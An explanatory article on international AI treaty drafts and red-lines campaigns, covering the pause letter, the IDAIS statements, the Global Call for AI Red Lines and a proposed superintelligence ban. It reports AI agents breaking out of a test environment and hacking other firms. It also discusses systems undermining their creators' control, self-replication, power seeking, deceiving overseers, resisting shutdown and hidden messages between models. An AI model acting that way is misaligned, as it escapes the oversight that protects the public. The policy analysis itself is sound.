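# International AI treaty proposals and AI red lines campaigns: what they ask for, who has signed them, and how they could be verified and enforced

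## What the proposals are, and the terms they use

International AI treaty proposals are documents in which researchers, campaigners, public figures or employees of AI companies ask governments to agree on common limits for artificial intelligence. Some are statements of one or two sentences that people can sign. Others are full legal drafts with numbered articles, which a foreign ministry could in principle propose for negotiation. The organisers of "AI red lines" campaigns, which are part of the same movement, want governments to set a short list of things that AI systems may not do or be used for.

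The movement took its present shape in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for government action only as a fallback. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement requested no particular measure. In its newsletter in 2025, the Center described its statement as an attempt to build consensus about the risk, and the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable. Neither document proposed a treaty. Most of the later documents address governments directly.

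### Why the authors want governments to act together

The case for an international agreement rests on competition. Suppose two companies both believe that AI would be safer if they both slowed down. If one slows and its rival does not, it loses customers, investors and influence over the technology, and the world is hardly safer. If the rival does slow, the company gains by carrying on. Each company therefore does better by carrying on whatever the other does, and both end up in a race that they like less than a joint slowdown. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the central comparison in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same reasoning applies to two countries, which is why the proposals seek more than national laws. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by AI company employees, says that each company and each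 country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. An agreement changes the choice by making each side's restraint conditional on everyone else's. This works only if each side can see what the others are doing, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out in its commentary on the statement, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Treaty drafters therefore devote space to verification (the methods by which parties check that others are complying) and enforcement (what the parties do to stop or penalise a violation).

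The argument holds only if every side prefers a joint slowdown to a race it might win. A government that expects to win, or that doubts the danger, is not in a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios reported that US laboratories and policymakers fear handing the lead to China. The claim that nobody slows down alone is also somewhat too strong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had to pause its own model training after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked other firms. Still, pausing after an accident at one's own company is very different from holding back for months while rivals catch up.

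### Letters, political agreements and treaties

An open letter is a public text that people and organisations sign. Its signatories endorse the text but take on no legal duty. For example, Z.ai, a Chinese developer of AI models, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the civil-society organisations CeSIA and The Future Society launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The signature does not legally bind Z.ai, and it does not commit China.

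A political agreement is a joint commitment by governments that is not legally binding. Ministers or heads of state can issue one at a summit without a parliamentary vote, and a government that breaks it damages only its reputation. Statements by leaders are political agreements. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) reports that more than 27 heads of state and government signed one in September 2026 calling for AI to remain under human control.

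A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, and joining usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty to show that it accepts the text and intends to join. It should then not undermine the treaty's purpose, but the obligations do not yet apply to it. The state gives its formal consent by ratifying the treaty, normally after a vote in its parliament. Once the treaty is in force, the state is a party and must comply. Decades can pass between signing and ratifying. In 1996 the United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, but the Senate voted it down in 1999 and the country has never become a party.

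*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), one of the earliest full drafts, follows this pattern. Andrea Miotti wrote it while at the AI company Conjecture. The treaty would be open for all states to sign. States that sign it would have to ratify, accept or approve it, and states that haven't signed could join in a single step, called accession.

Campaigners often write "agreement" without saying which kind they mean. The English text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, while the French text asks for an "accord politique international", a political agreement. The organisers' FAQ fits the French wording better. It suggests that by the deadline the UN General Assembly could take up a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing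 states could issue a ministerial statement to launch negotiations on a binding treaty. On that reading, a treaty would come after the deadline. But the call also asks for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the same date, and it is hard to see how a ministerial statement that only opens talks could achieve that.

### Red lines, superintelligence and computing power

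A **red line** is a specific AI behaviour or use that an agreement would prohibit under all circumstances. The organisers of the Global Call distinguish between behaviours and uses. Giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons would be a forbidden use, which people can choose to avoid. Copying itself to other computers without human authorisation would be a forbidden behaviour, which a system might carry out against its developer's wishes. A ban on a use therefore applies to whoever operates the system, while a ban on a behaviour applies largely to the developer, who has to establish what the system can do before anyone runs it.

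**Superintelligence**, as defined in the Statement on Superintelligence, is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute published the statement, an open letter, in October 2025. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify because it can only play chess, but a system that also outdid the best people at contract law, chip design and persuasion might. Miotti set a lower bar, defining superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "in most or all domains", and his treaty would also ban AI that merely equals humans across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Two bans on superintelligence can therefore stop developers at quite different points.

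Nobody can measure a system's intelligence before it exists, so drafters base their rules on training compute, which they can count. **Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must report a training run or may not carry it out. Miotti proposed two thresholds, under which states would regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP and ban those above 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros). He described compute as an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. His treaty therefore has the parties meet at least once a year to review the thresholds.

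An **H100-equivalent** is a unit of chip capacity equal to one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. A data centre with 1,000 chips that each work at half the speed of an H100 holds 500 H100-equivalents. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, an H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, 1,000 of them would need about 12 days to reach 10^24 operations, but in practice it would take nearer a month, because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Miotti's draft counts operations at 32-bit precision, at which the same chip is far slower, and details like this determine who exceeds a compute limit. A register of H100-equivalents shows who has enough hardware to exceed such a limit.

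### The documents, 2023 to 2026

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that spans almost the whole period, Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

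These scientists' proposals have changed over time. In Beijing in 2024 they recommended red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists among them a ban on developing systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. Their statement from Venice later that year, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), covers emergency preparedness, research into verification, and a framework that would require developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross lines like those from Beijing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* records that the Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In London in April 2026, according to the text published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤*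 (2026), the scientists expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they asked for a legal compact on testing models before release.

The requests fall into three kinds. Some would prohibit particular behaviours and uses and leave other AI development alone. Others would prohibit or cap development itself, on the view that a sufficiently capable system is dangerous whatever its owner intends. The rest would begin with oversight bodies and the tools for a slowdown. The most recent example is the scientists' containment letter of 13 October 2026. Its recommendations, quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, include an international body to standardise containment practices and track failures. The table groups the documents by their main request.

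| Date | Document | What its authors asked for | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | Laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Development |
| May 2023 | Extinction-risk statement, Center for AI Safety | The world treats extinction risk from AI as a priority | No specific measure |
| October 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford | Global action on AI safety | Oversight and tools |
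| November 2023 | Treaty draft by Miotti | States ban AI above 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and human-level AI | Development |
| March 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing | States agree on red lines for AI development | Behaviours and uses |
| September 2024 | IDAIS-Venice | States prepare for emergencies and support independent verification research | Oversight and tools |
| July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai | States cooperate against misaligned AI | Oversight and tools |
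| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Governments agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | Behaviours and uses |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Development |
| November 2025 | Draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit | States postpone superintelligence until safeguards exist, possibly for decades | Development |
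| April 2026 | IDAIS-London | States jointly counter AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Oversight and tools |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government supports an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | Oversight and tools |
| October 2026 | Scientists' containment letter | Developers keep cyber-capable models off outside networks by default; an international body sets standards | Oversight and tools |

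The Global Call leaves scientists and diplomats to define the red lines. Its organisers offer examples, but the call itself sets no red lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted at the launch. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want a means of slowing down to be in place in case the world needs it. They do not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observed. They are particularly worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train further AI systems.

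Some proposals also fit more than one category. The containment letter combines a new international body with an immediate restriction on developers. The organisers of the Global Call want any eventual treaty to include a list of prohibitions, a way to audit compliance and an independent body to oversee it, so their plan would also create new institutions. A year after the launch, both organisations joined AI Safety Connect in a narrower request to limit AI systems that improve themselves until they can do so safely.

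The proposals differ mainly over what has to come first. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* hold that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier AI development deliberately, so they start with those tools. Under Miotti's treaty, states would accept the cap when they join and then negotiate the agency that polices it.

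## Red lines on what AI systems may do and be used for

Supporters of red lines begin with a list of things that should never happen. Governments need to agree only on a few outcomes that none of them wants, even if they disagree about how fast AI should advance, which country should lead, or whether anyone will ever build superintelligence. The United States and China compete over most of AI, but neither gains if a terrorist group gets expert help with a pathogen, or if a model copies itself onto computers that nobody controls. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree".

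Supporters also argue that red lines would let useful AI continue. A company that sells translation or coding tools would have to show that its systems avoid a few forbidden acts, but could otherwise improve them as fast as it liked. In principle, that makes red lines much less burdensome than a cap on computing power. In practice, the burden would depend on which acts are forbidden and what developers have to prove. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 took a strict position on both.

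### The Beijing list

At the two-day Beijing meeting, scientists and governance experts agreed a statement on the first day and took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. According to the hosts' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is one side's report of a private conversation, but it suggests that Chinese officials were willing to discuss the subject.

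IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, and the signatories planned to add more at later meetings.

Their red line on autonomous replication or improvement rules out any system that can copy or upgrade itself, or create new AI of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". This wording forbids the ability itself, so a model that could copy itself would violate it even if it never had. It also requires people to assist as well as approve, and an engineer who tells a model to train its successor and then leaves it unattended has hardly assisted.

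The red line on power seeking forbids actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence. A system that rents extra servers to finish a job for its user has gained some power. If it rents them to keep itself running after the user has cancelled the job, it has clearly gone too far. Most difficult cases lie between these two, and "unduly" does not settle them.

Under the weapons red line, no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. "Substantially" implies a comparison with what the same person could do with textbooks and a search engine. A chatbot that explains how vaccines work would be allowed, even though a weapons designer might also want that information. This red line has the strongest legal basis of the five because most countries have already joined both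 conventions.

The red line on cyberattacks forbids AI systems that can autonomously carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It does not cover a program that helps a hacker write a phishing email, since the hacker still carries out the attack. The scientists made no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies. The argument from shared interests is weaker here, because governments break into each other's networks and some would presumably like AI that can do this well.

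The last line prohibits systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about their ability to cross the other four lines, or their likelihood of doing so. It doesn't cover other deception, such as bluffing at poker. The other lines depend on this one, because a developer can't test for a dangerous ability that the system successfully hides.

### Who has to prove what

The Beijing signatories want developers to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". They named rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as acceptable evidence. Software companies, by contrast, normally release a product and fix faults as people find them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, written by supporters of the Global Call for the OECD's AI policy website, argues for proof in advance because fines and lawsuits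 come after the harm and are no use if that harm is an irreversible loss of human control. The article's model is nuclear power, where operators have to show that the probability of failure is extremely low before they switch a plant on. Regulators set that standard according to what the public needs, whether or not anyone yet knows how to build a plant that meets it.

The same supporters concede that developers of many current large language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Nobody understands how these models work internally well enough, and users keep finding prompts that get round the safeguards. The supporters say a developer who cannot supply the proof would have to "go back to the drawing board".

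This is a serious problem for the claim that useful AI could continue under red lines. If governments demanded something close to mathematical proof, even a short list of forbidden acts could keep most of today's large models off the market, including those people use for translation and coding. If they accepted rigorous testing instead, most products could probably stay, but regulators would have to accept that a system might behave differently outside the tests. The Beijing wording allows either standard, so the standard of proof may matter more to ordinary AI companies than the list of forbidden acts.

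Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a lead organiser of the Global Call, asked at a panel during the week of its launch whether red lines would "stop innovation". According to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre replied that "unbridled AI development" is not the same as progress, and that diplomacy had helped the world avoid the worst outcomes of nuclear technology. He is right that a society can choose which technologies to pursue. But his answer doesn't indicate how much useful work the lines would stop, and a government would need some estimate of that before it signed.

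The Beijing signatories also outlined how states could enforce the lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability to keep track of what developers were building within their borders. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and an international audit would check whether each country's rules met the global standard. Companies from countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. This could work well against a company with customers abroad, but it would not deter a military laboratory, which sells nothing abroad.

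### What Shanghai and London added

By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists thought some of the dangers had arrived. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier IDAIS statements had treated the risks as largely in the future. (Concordia AI works on AI safety in China, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.) The signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". That is a step towards the Beijing line on deception but falls short of it, because that line concerns systems that can consistently mislead their makers.

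The organisers' summary, published by IDAIS, lists three requests. Developers should evaluate their systems rigorously and monitor them before and after release. The international community should set "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should also work on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safeguards afterwards. The Beijing signatories had already asked for multilateral institutions. The main change in Shanghai was the emphasis on verification, which makes red lines harder to write because compliance with each one would have to be checkable.

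In London in April 2026, the scientists narrowed their subject to cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors, and did not use the term "red lines". They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached a threshold would undergo testing, and its developer would delay wider release if necessary. The statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in full, says such delays are "not necessarily permanent". They would give defenders time to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit. Delay matters most for open-weight models, because once developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall them.

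A threshold of this kind is weaker than a red line, since a developer can cross it once the tests and repairs are complete. The scientists had a practical reason to prefer it, because some frontier systems had probably already crossed the red line as worded in Beijing. They reported that frontier systems could already find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and could carry out operations that once took specialists weeks. Once developers have built a forbidden ability, governments can no longer prevent it and have to control who gets it and when. The London proposals therefore include early access for verified defenders, identity checks for users of the strongest cyber models, and tiered oversight of biological capabilities, like the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

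The London approach fits the argument from shared interests better than the Beijing red line on cyberattacks does, because a government that hacks its rivals can still want to keep the same tools away from criminals and terrorists.

### The Global Call's examples

The Global Call is broader than any of the IDAIS statements and less specific. Its signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". They want the agreement to build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and to hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. The organisers chose 2026 because they think effective intervention will soon become harder. Among other evidence, they cite expert forecasts with a median date of 2027 for AI that can replicate and spread across the internet on its own.

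The table summarises the ten example red lines in the campaign's FAQ. The organisers think these could win broad support, but the campaign does not endorse any particular red line.

| Type | Example | What an agreement would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI |
| Use | Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
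| Use | Mass surveillance | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
| Use | Impersonation | AI that makes users believe they are dealing with a human |
| Use | Children's safety | AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
| Use | Mass persuasion | Manipulating large populations with AI that persuades better than human experts |
| Behaviour | Cyber | Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
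| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps people to develop such weapons |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Developing or deploying AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation |
| Behaviour | Termination principle | Developing AI that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of it |

These examples vary a lot in how well they support the claim that rivals can agree, and nuclear command supports it best. The leaders of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and neither country had to give up anything it wanted. Mass surveillance is a much harder case. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a recommendation against it in 2021, but the recommendation is not binding, and some of those states use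 AI to watch their own populations. There is also demand for autonomous weapons. An agreement to restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons would require governments to give up tools that some of them value, unlike an agreement to prevent disasters that everybody fears.

Bans on the four behaviours would also affect developers at different stages. The cyber example would prohibit only uncontrolled release, so a company could still build a dangerous agent and keep it under control in its own laboratory. The organisers suggest that the ban should cover at least three abilities: mass phishing campaigns that a novice could run, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, and the discovery of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The termination principle would apply much earlier, during development, because a developer would need a reliable way to shut a system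 down before knowing whether it might resist.

Some harms can be prohibited as both a use and a behaviour, and the supporters writing on the OECD's website give impersonation as an example. Banning the use stops people from directing an AI system to pose as someone, while banning the behaviour requires developers to build systems that never claim to be human, whatever the user asks. The ban on behaviour is a useful backstop against people who ignore the ban on use, but such bans can also prohibit features that many customers would want. The supporters also suggest that an AI agent should never monitor public streets for security purposes, even on a user's instructions, which could rule out a doorbell camera that warns its owner about a stranger outside.

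A shorter list avoids some of this trouble. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling weapons of mass destruction as examples of behavioural red lines, and says that such lines are not meant to cover every undesirable behaviour. Rivals seem more likely to accept those three than all ten of the campaign's examples.

The campaign's organisers argue that companies have already begun to apply behavioural lines. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The FAQ also quotes OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company would halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Both promises allow a company to continue once its safeguards are adequate, and in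 these voluntary schemes the company largely decides when that is. The promises are a useful starting point for definitions, but a red line in the campaign's own sense allows no exceptions. To turn them into red lines, governments would have to stop developers from making that decision themselves.

### From examples to a treaty

The organisers want any future treaty to rest on three pillars: prohibitions, audits and an oversight body that the parties set up.

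The organisers expect enforcement to work at three levels. The treaty would give all parties the same rules, so that a company could not escape them by moving abroad. National governments would turn those rules into domestic law, license advanced AI systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body would write standard auditing methods and check independently that systems from any country comply. They would model this body on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and they think the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help.

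If a company wants to release a model that gives substantial help with nerve agents, international auditors find the problem, and the company's own government refuses a licence or imposes a fine. If that government ordered the model for its army, the auditors might still find the problem, but the scheme has no penalties except those imposed by the government that broke the rule.

The organisers also proposed a diplomatic timetable:

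- A group of willing countries, perhaps drawn from those already working together on AI through the G7, would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.
- The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which lines are technically clear and verifiable.
- States would endorse some initial lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, starting from the companies' Seoul commitments.
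- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would consult scientists, civil society and industry, and summarise a set of lines in an outcome document in Geneva in July 2026.
- By the end of the year, a UN General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement would open the way to treaty negotiations.

Even if every step had worked, governments would have had about five months between the Geneva meeting and the deadline. That might be enough for a resolution, but the Chemical Weapons Convention took well over a decade to negotiate and bring into force.

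The organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can agree on binding limits. Its verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which rival states negotiated during the Cold War. That treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining. The two cases support the organisers' view that prohibitions need verification, but they also show that governments sometimes agree to prohibitions without it.

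### What the workshops produced

In the six months after its launch, the campaign held six workshops in five countries, with events in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris, and engaged with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The organisers report that the same six risk domains came up independently every time: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. They see this as a sign that views on what is unacceptable may be converging.

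It is a fairly weak sign, because the attendees had accepted an invitation to discuss red lines and all six domains also appear among the campaign's own examples. The organisers may have brought the list, or extended it after listening to participants. Even where people agree that a domain is dangerous, they still have to write the prohibition.

The most detailed account of a workshop is The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which covers a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that met in London in December 2025. The session included 76 experts from 16 countries. According to the report, its red lines and recommendations "do not represent full consensus among participants" but are ideas that attracted notable support. The participants' seven domains included two that are missing from the campaign's six: autonomous control of critical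 infrastructure, and human rights and justice.

Participants considered some very specific red lines, such as bans on models that update their own parameters in real time, models that can send each other hidden coded messages, and AI that decides criminal sentences. They disagreed about other lines. Some wanted strict bans to protect children from AI, while others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's own right to free expression. Participants also noted that developers already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. They expected governments and companies to invoke national security to get around the red lines.

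The participants were sceptical about a treaty in the near term. They broadly agreed that governments should start with smaller steps through existing laws and coalitions, such as safety conditions in public contracts and model laws that each country can adapt. A health ministry could, for example, refuse to buy any AI system that had not passed an independent test. For weapons of mass destruction, several participants preferred to extend existing conventions to AI through court rulings, because a new treaty might be weaker. Their scepticism carries some weight because The Future Society, which published it, also co-leads the campaign for an international agreement. However, conditions in public contracts would not bind a developer that does not want to sell to the government.

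### A call without a list

The obvious criticism of the Global Call is that it asks for too little, because almost anyone can agree to prohibit the unacceptable if nobody has to define it. A government that uses AI for mass surveillance could welcome the call and then propose a list that covers only nuclear launch.

The organisers reply that the list must come from talks between scientists and diplomats, not from campaigners. They want specialists in each field to propose the lines, and point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which reported in March 2026 on ways people might misuse AI in connection with chemical weapons. This division of labour is reasonable, because chemists are better placed than campaigners to judge what counts as substantial help with a nerve agent, and governments are more likely to keep rules they negotiated themselves. The Beijing scientists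 also showed that experts can draft a list in a couple of days. Getting states to adopt one is harder, and a list from campaigners would not have helped much with that.

The organisers haven't said which subjects an agreement must cover, though they could have done so and still left the drafting to others. A resolution with a single uncontroversial prohibition could therefore arguably meet the call. The six domains from their workshops would make a sensible minimum.

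## A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in". The Global Call, published a month earlier, had set a deadline but left open what to prohibit. The *Statement* sets no deadline, and it does not say who would impose the ban, where it would apply or how anyone would enforce it.

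The stated aim is to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when people know it and also know that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately dislikes the race may keep quiet because she thinks she is alone, and a senator may avoid the subject for the same reason. A public list of names lets both see that others agree. A short, loose sentence works better for this than a detailed plan, because each extra detail would put off some signatories. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

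Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that it goes further than the one-sentence warning about extinction from 2023 but, unlike that year's pause letter, would not stop the AI development then under way. He added that its loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would change very little in that time.

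### The argument for a ban

The case for the ban rests on four premises:

1. Leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Nobody can yet show that people would be able to control it.
3. If people lost control of it, the harm could be irreversible.
4. When a product could do irreversible harm, its maker should have to show that it is safe before going ahead.

If all four are true, nobody should build superintelligence until somebody supplies the evidence. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended this argument in November 2025 against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan. The podcaster Liron Shapira hosted the debate and published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

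Few dispute that companies say they want superintelligence. A month before the Statement's launch, Sam Altman said superintelligence could arrive within five years, SpaceDaily reported. Ball suspects that executives use the word loosely and may mean something milder than the Statement does.

On control, Tegmark cited a calculation he had made with three students about scalable oversight, a popular approach in which people use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. He said the approach failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That figure depends on assumptions that nobody can check against a real superintelligence. But the argument depends only on the claim that nobody has yet shown how to keep control, and Ball did not say that anyone had.

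The two men disagree far more about how likely a disaster is. Ball put the chance that AI systems take over and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01%, even without new regulation. Tegmark put the chance of losing control without safety standards at above 90%. Ball would normally rely on lawsuits, but when Tegmark asked who would receive the money "if we're all extinct", he conceded that liability would not help in that case. He still saw no persuasive account of how extinction would happen.

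Like the supporters of red lines, Tegmark wants proof of safety in advance. His main model is medicine, where a drug company runs trials to measure benefits and side effects, and experts with no money at stake decide whether to approve the drug. Ball replied that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation authorities check a long list of positive claims about a plane's parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a standard, but do not require proof that the plane will never crash. No such list exists for a system that can do almost anything. Ball is right about this, and right that good standards usually come from experience, though Tegmark does not want to wait for that experience.

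The benefits lost to a ban would depend on what it covers. Tegmark argues that controllable tools, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, could deliver most of the benefits people want from AI. Ball expects that by about 2030 a system will have solved the great open problems of mathematics and will reason about law better than any lawyer, without being dangerous, and he fears that a ban would cover it. Under the Statement's definition, it would be covered only if it also outperformed people at essentially everything else. But the press release for the launch, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, now dated March 2026, describes superintelligence as AI that beats all humans at "most cognitive tasks", which could well include Ball's system.

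### Who would judge the science

The Statement contains no procedure for deciding when scientists agree. A broad consensus could mean two-thirds of AI researchers in a survey, or near-unanimity on an expert panel. The choice of experts matters as much as the share who agree. Researchers at AI companies know the newest systems best, but their income depends on the answer. Academics are more independent but often cannot examine a model before its release. The UN's scientific panel on AI is an obvious candidate to make the judgment, though governments would have to assign it the task and give it access to the companies' evidence.

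The Statement's wording is also stricter than it seems. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so they would need both a proven method of control and trust that developers would use it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer document that the institute and many other organisations have signed, requires consensus only that superintelligence *can* be built safely. One careful laboratory could satisfy the Declaration's condition, but not the Statement's if its rivals were careless.

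Ball's main objection is that the evidence may be impossible to collect. He argued that finding out whether a superintelligence is safe requires building at least large parts of it and studying them in confinement. If the ban forbids this work, the consensus can never form. If the ban exempts an approved group, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball also considers dangerous.

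Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, but thinks developers could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with other technologies. Researchers could also test methods of control on weaker systems, which the ban would still allow. That answers part of Ball's objection. But a method that works on a weaker system might fail on a stronger one, so scientists would eventually have to approve an untried step. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, published by If Anyone Builds It and written by supporters of a ban, compares banning one more technology to nuclear arms treaties, which did not lead to totalitarianism. This is a fair reply to people who fear the ban itself, but Ball worries about whoever receives the exemption.

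### What would count as public buy-in

The Statement does not specify which public has to agree. One signatory, writing in *The perpetual technological cage*, argued that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the gains. On that reasoning, people in every country should have a say, which would be hard to arrange. The Human Rights Foundation (2026) warns against mistaking the lack of visible opposition to AI in China for consensus, because the authorities have silenced independent critics. Asking only the public in the developer's country would be simpler but would leave out most of the people at risk.

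Companies could also try to create the buy-in themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), or people would be angry and not let the company build it. The Statement provides no way to distinguish informed consent from support won through advertising.

The institute's evidence that the public has not agreed so far is a poll it released with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports online interviews with 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence, and rated reasons for and against building it. The pollster's totals imply roughly this split:

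| Position on superhuman AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds the top two rows to get 64%. That is a fair summary of opposition to building superhuman AI now, although nearly half of that 64% went further than the Statement and would never allow it. The institute's claim that only 5% support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development" is weaker, because the 11% who would leave development to normal business processes arguably accept the status quo too. Tegmark stretched the figure further in the press release, saying that 95%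 of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes everyone who did not choose the fastest option.

The wording may have influenced the answers. Respondents read that many researchers think the jump from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. The description also mentioned "enormous benefits", so it was not one-sided, but most people don't form their opinions about AI by reading a description like this. In a separate question about approaches to development, 39% of daily AI users supported unrestricted development.

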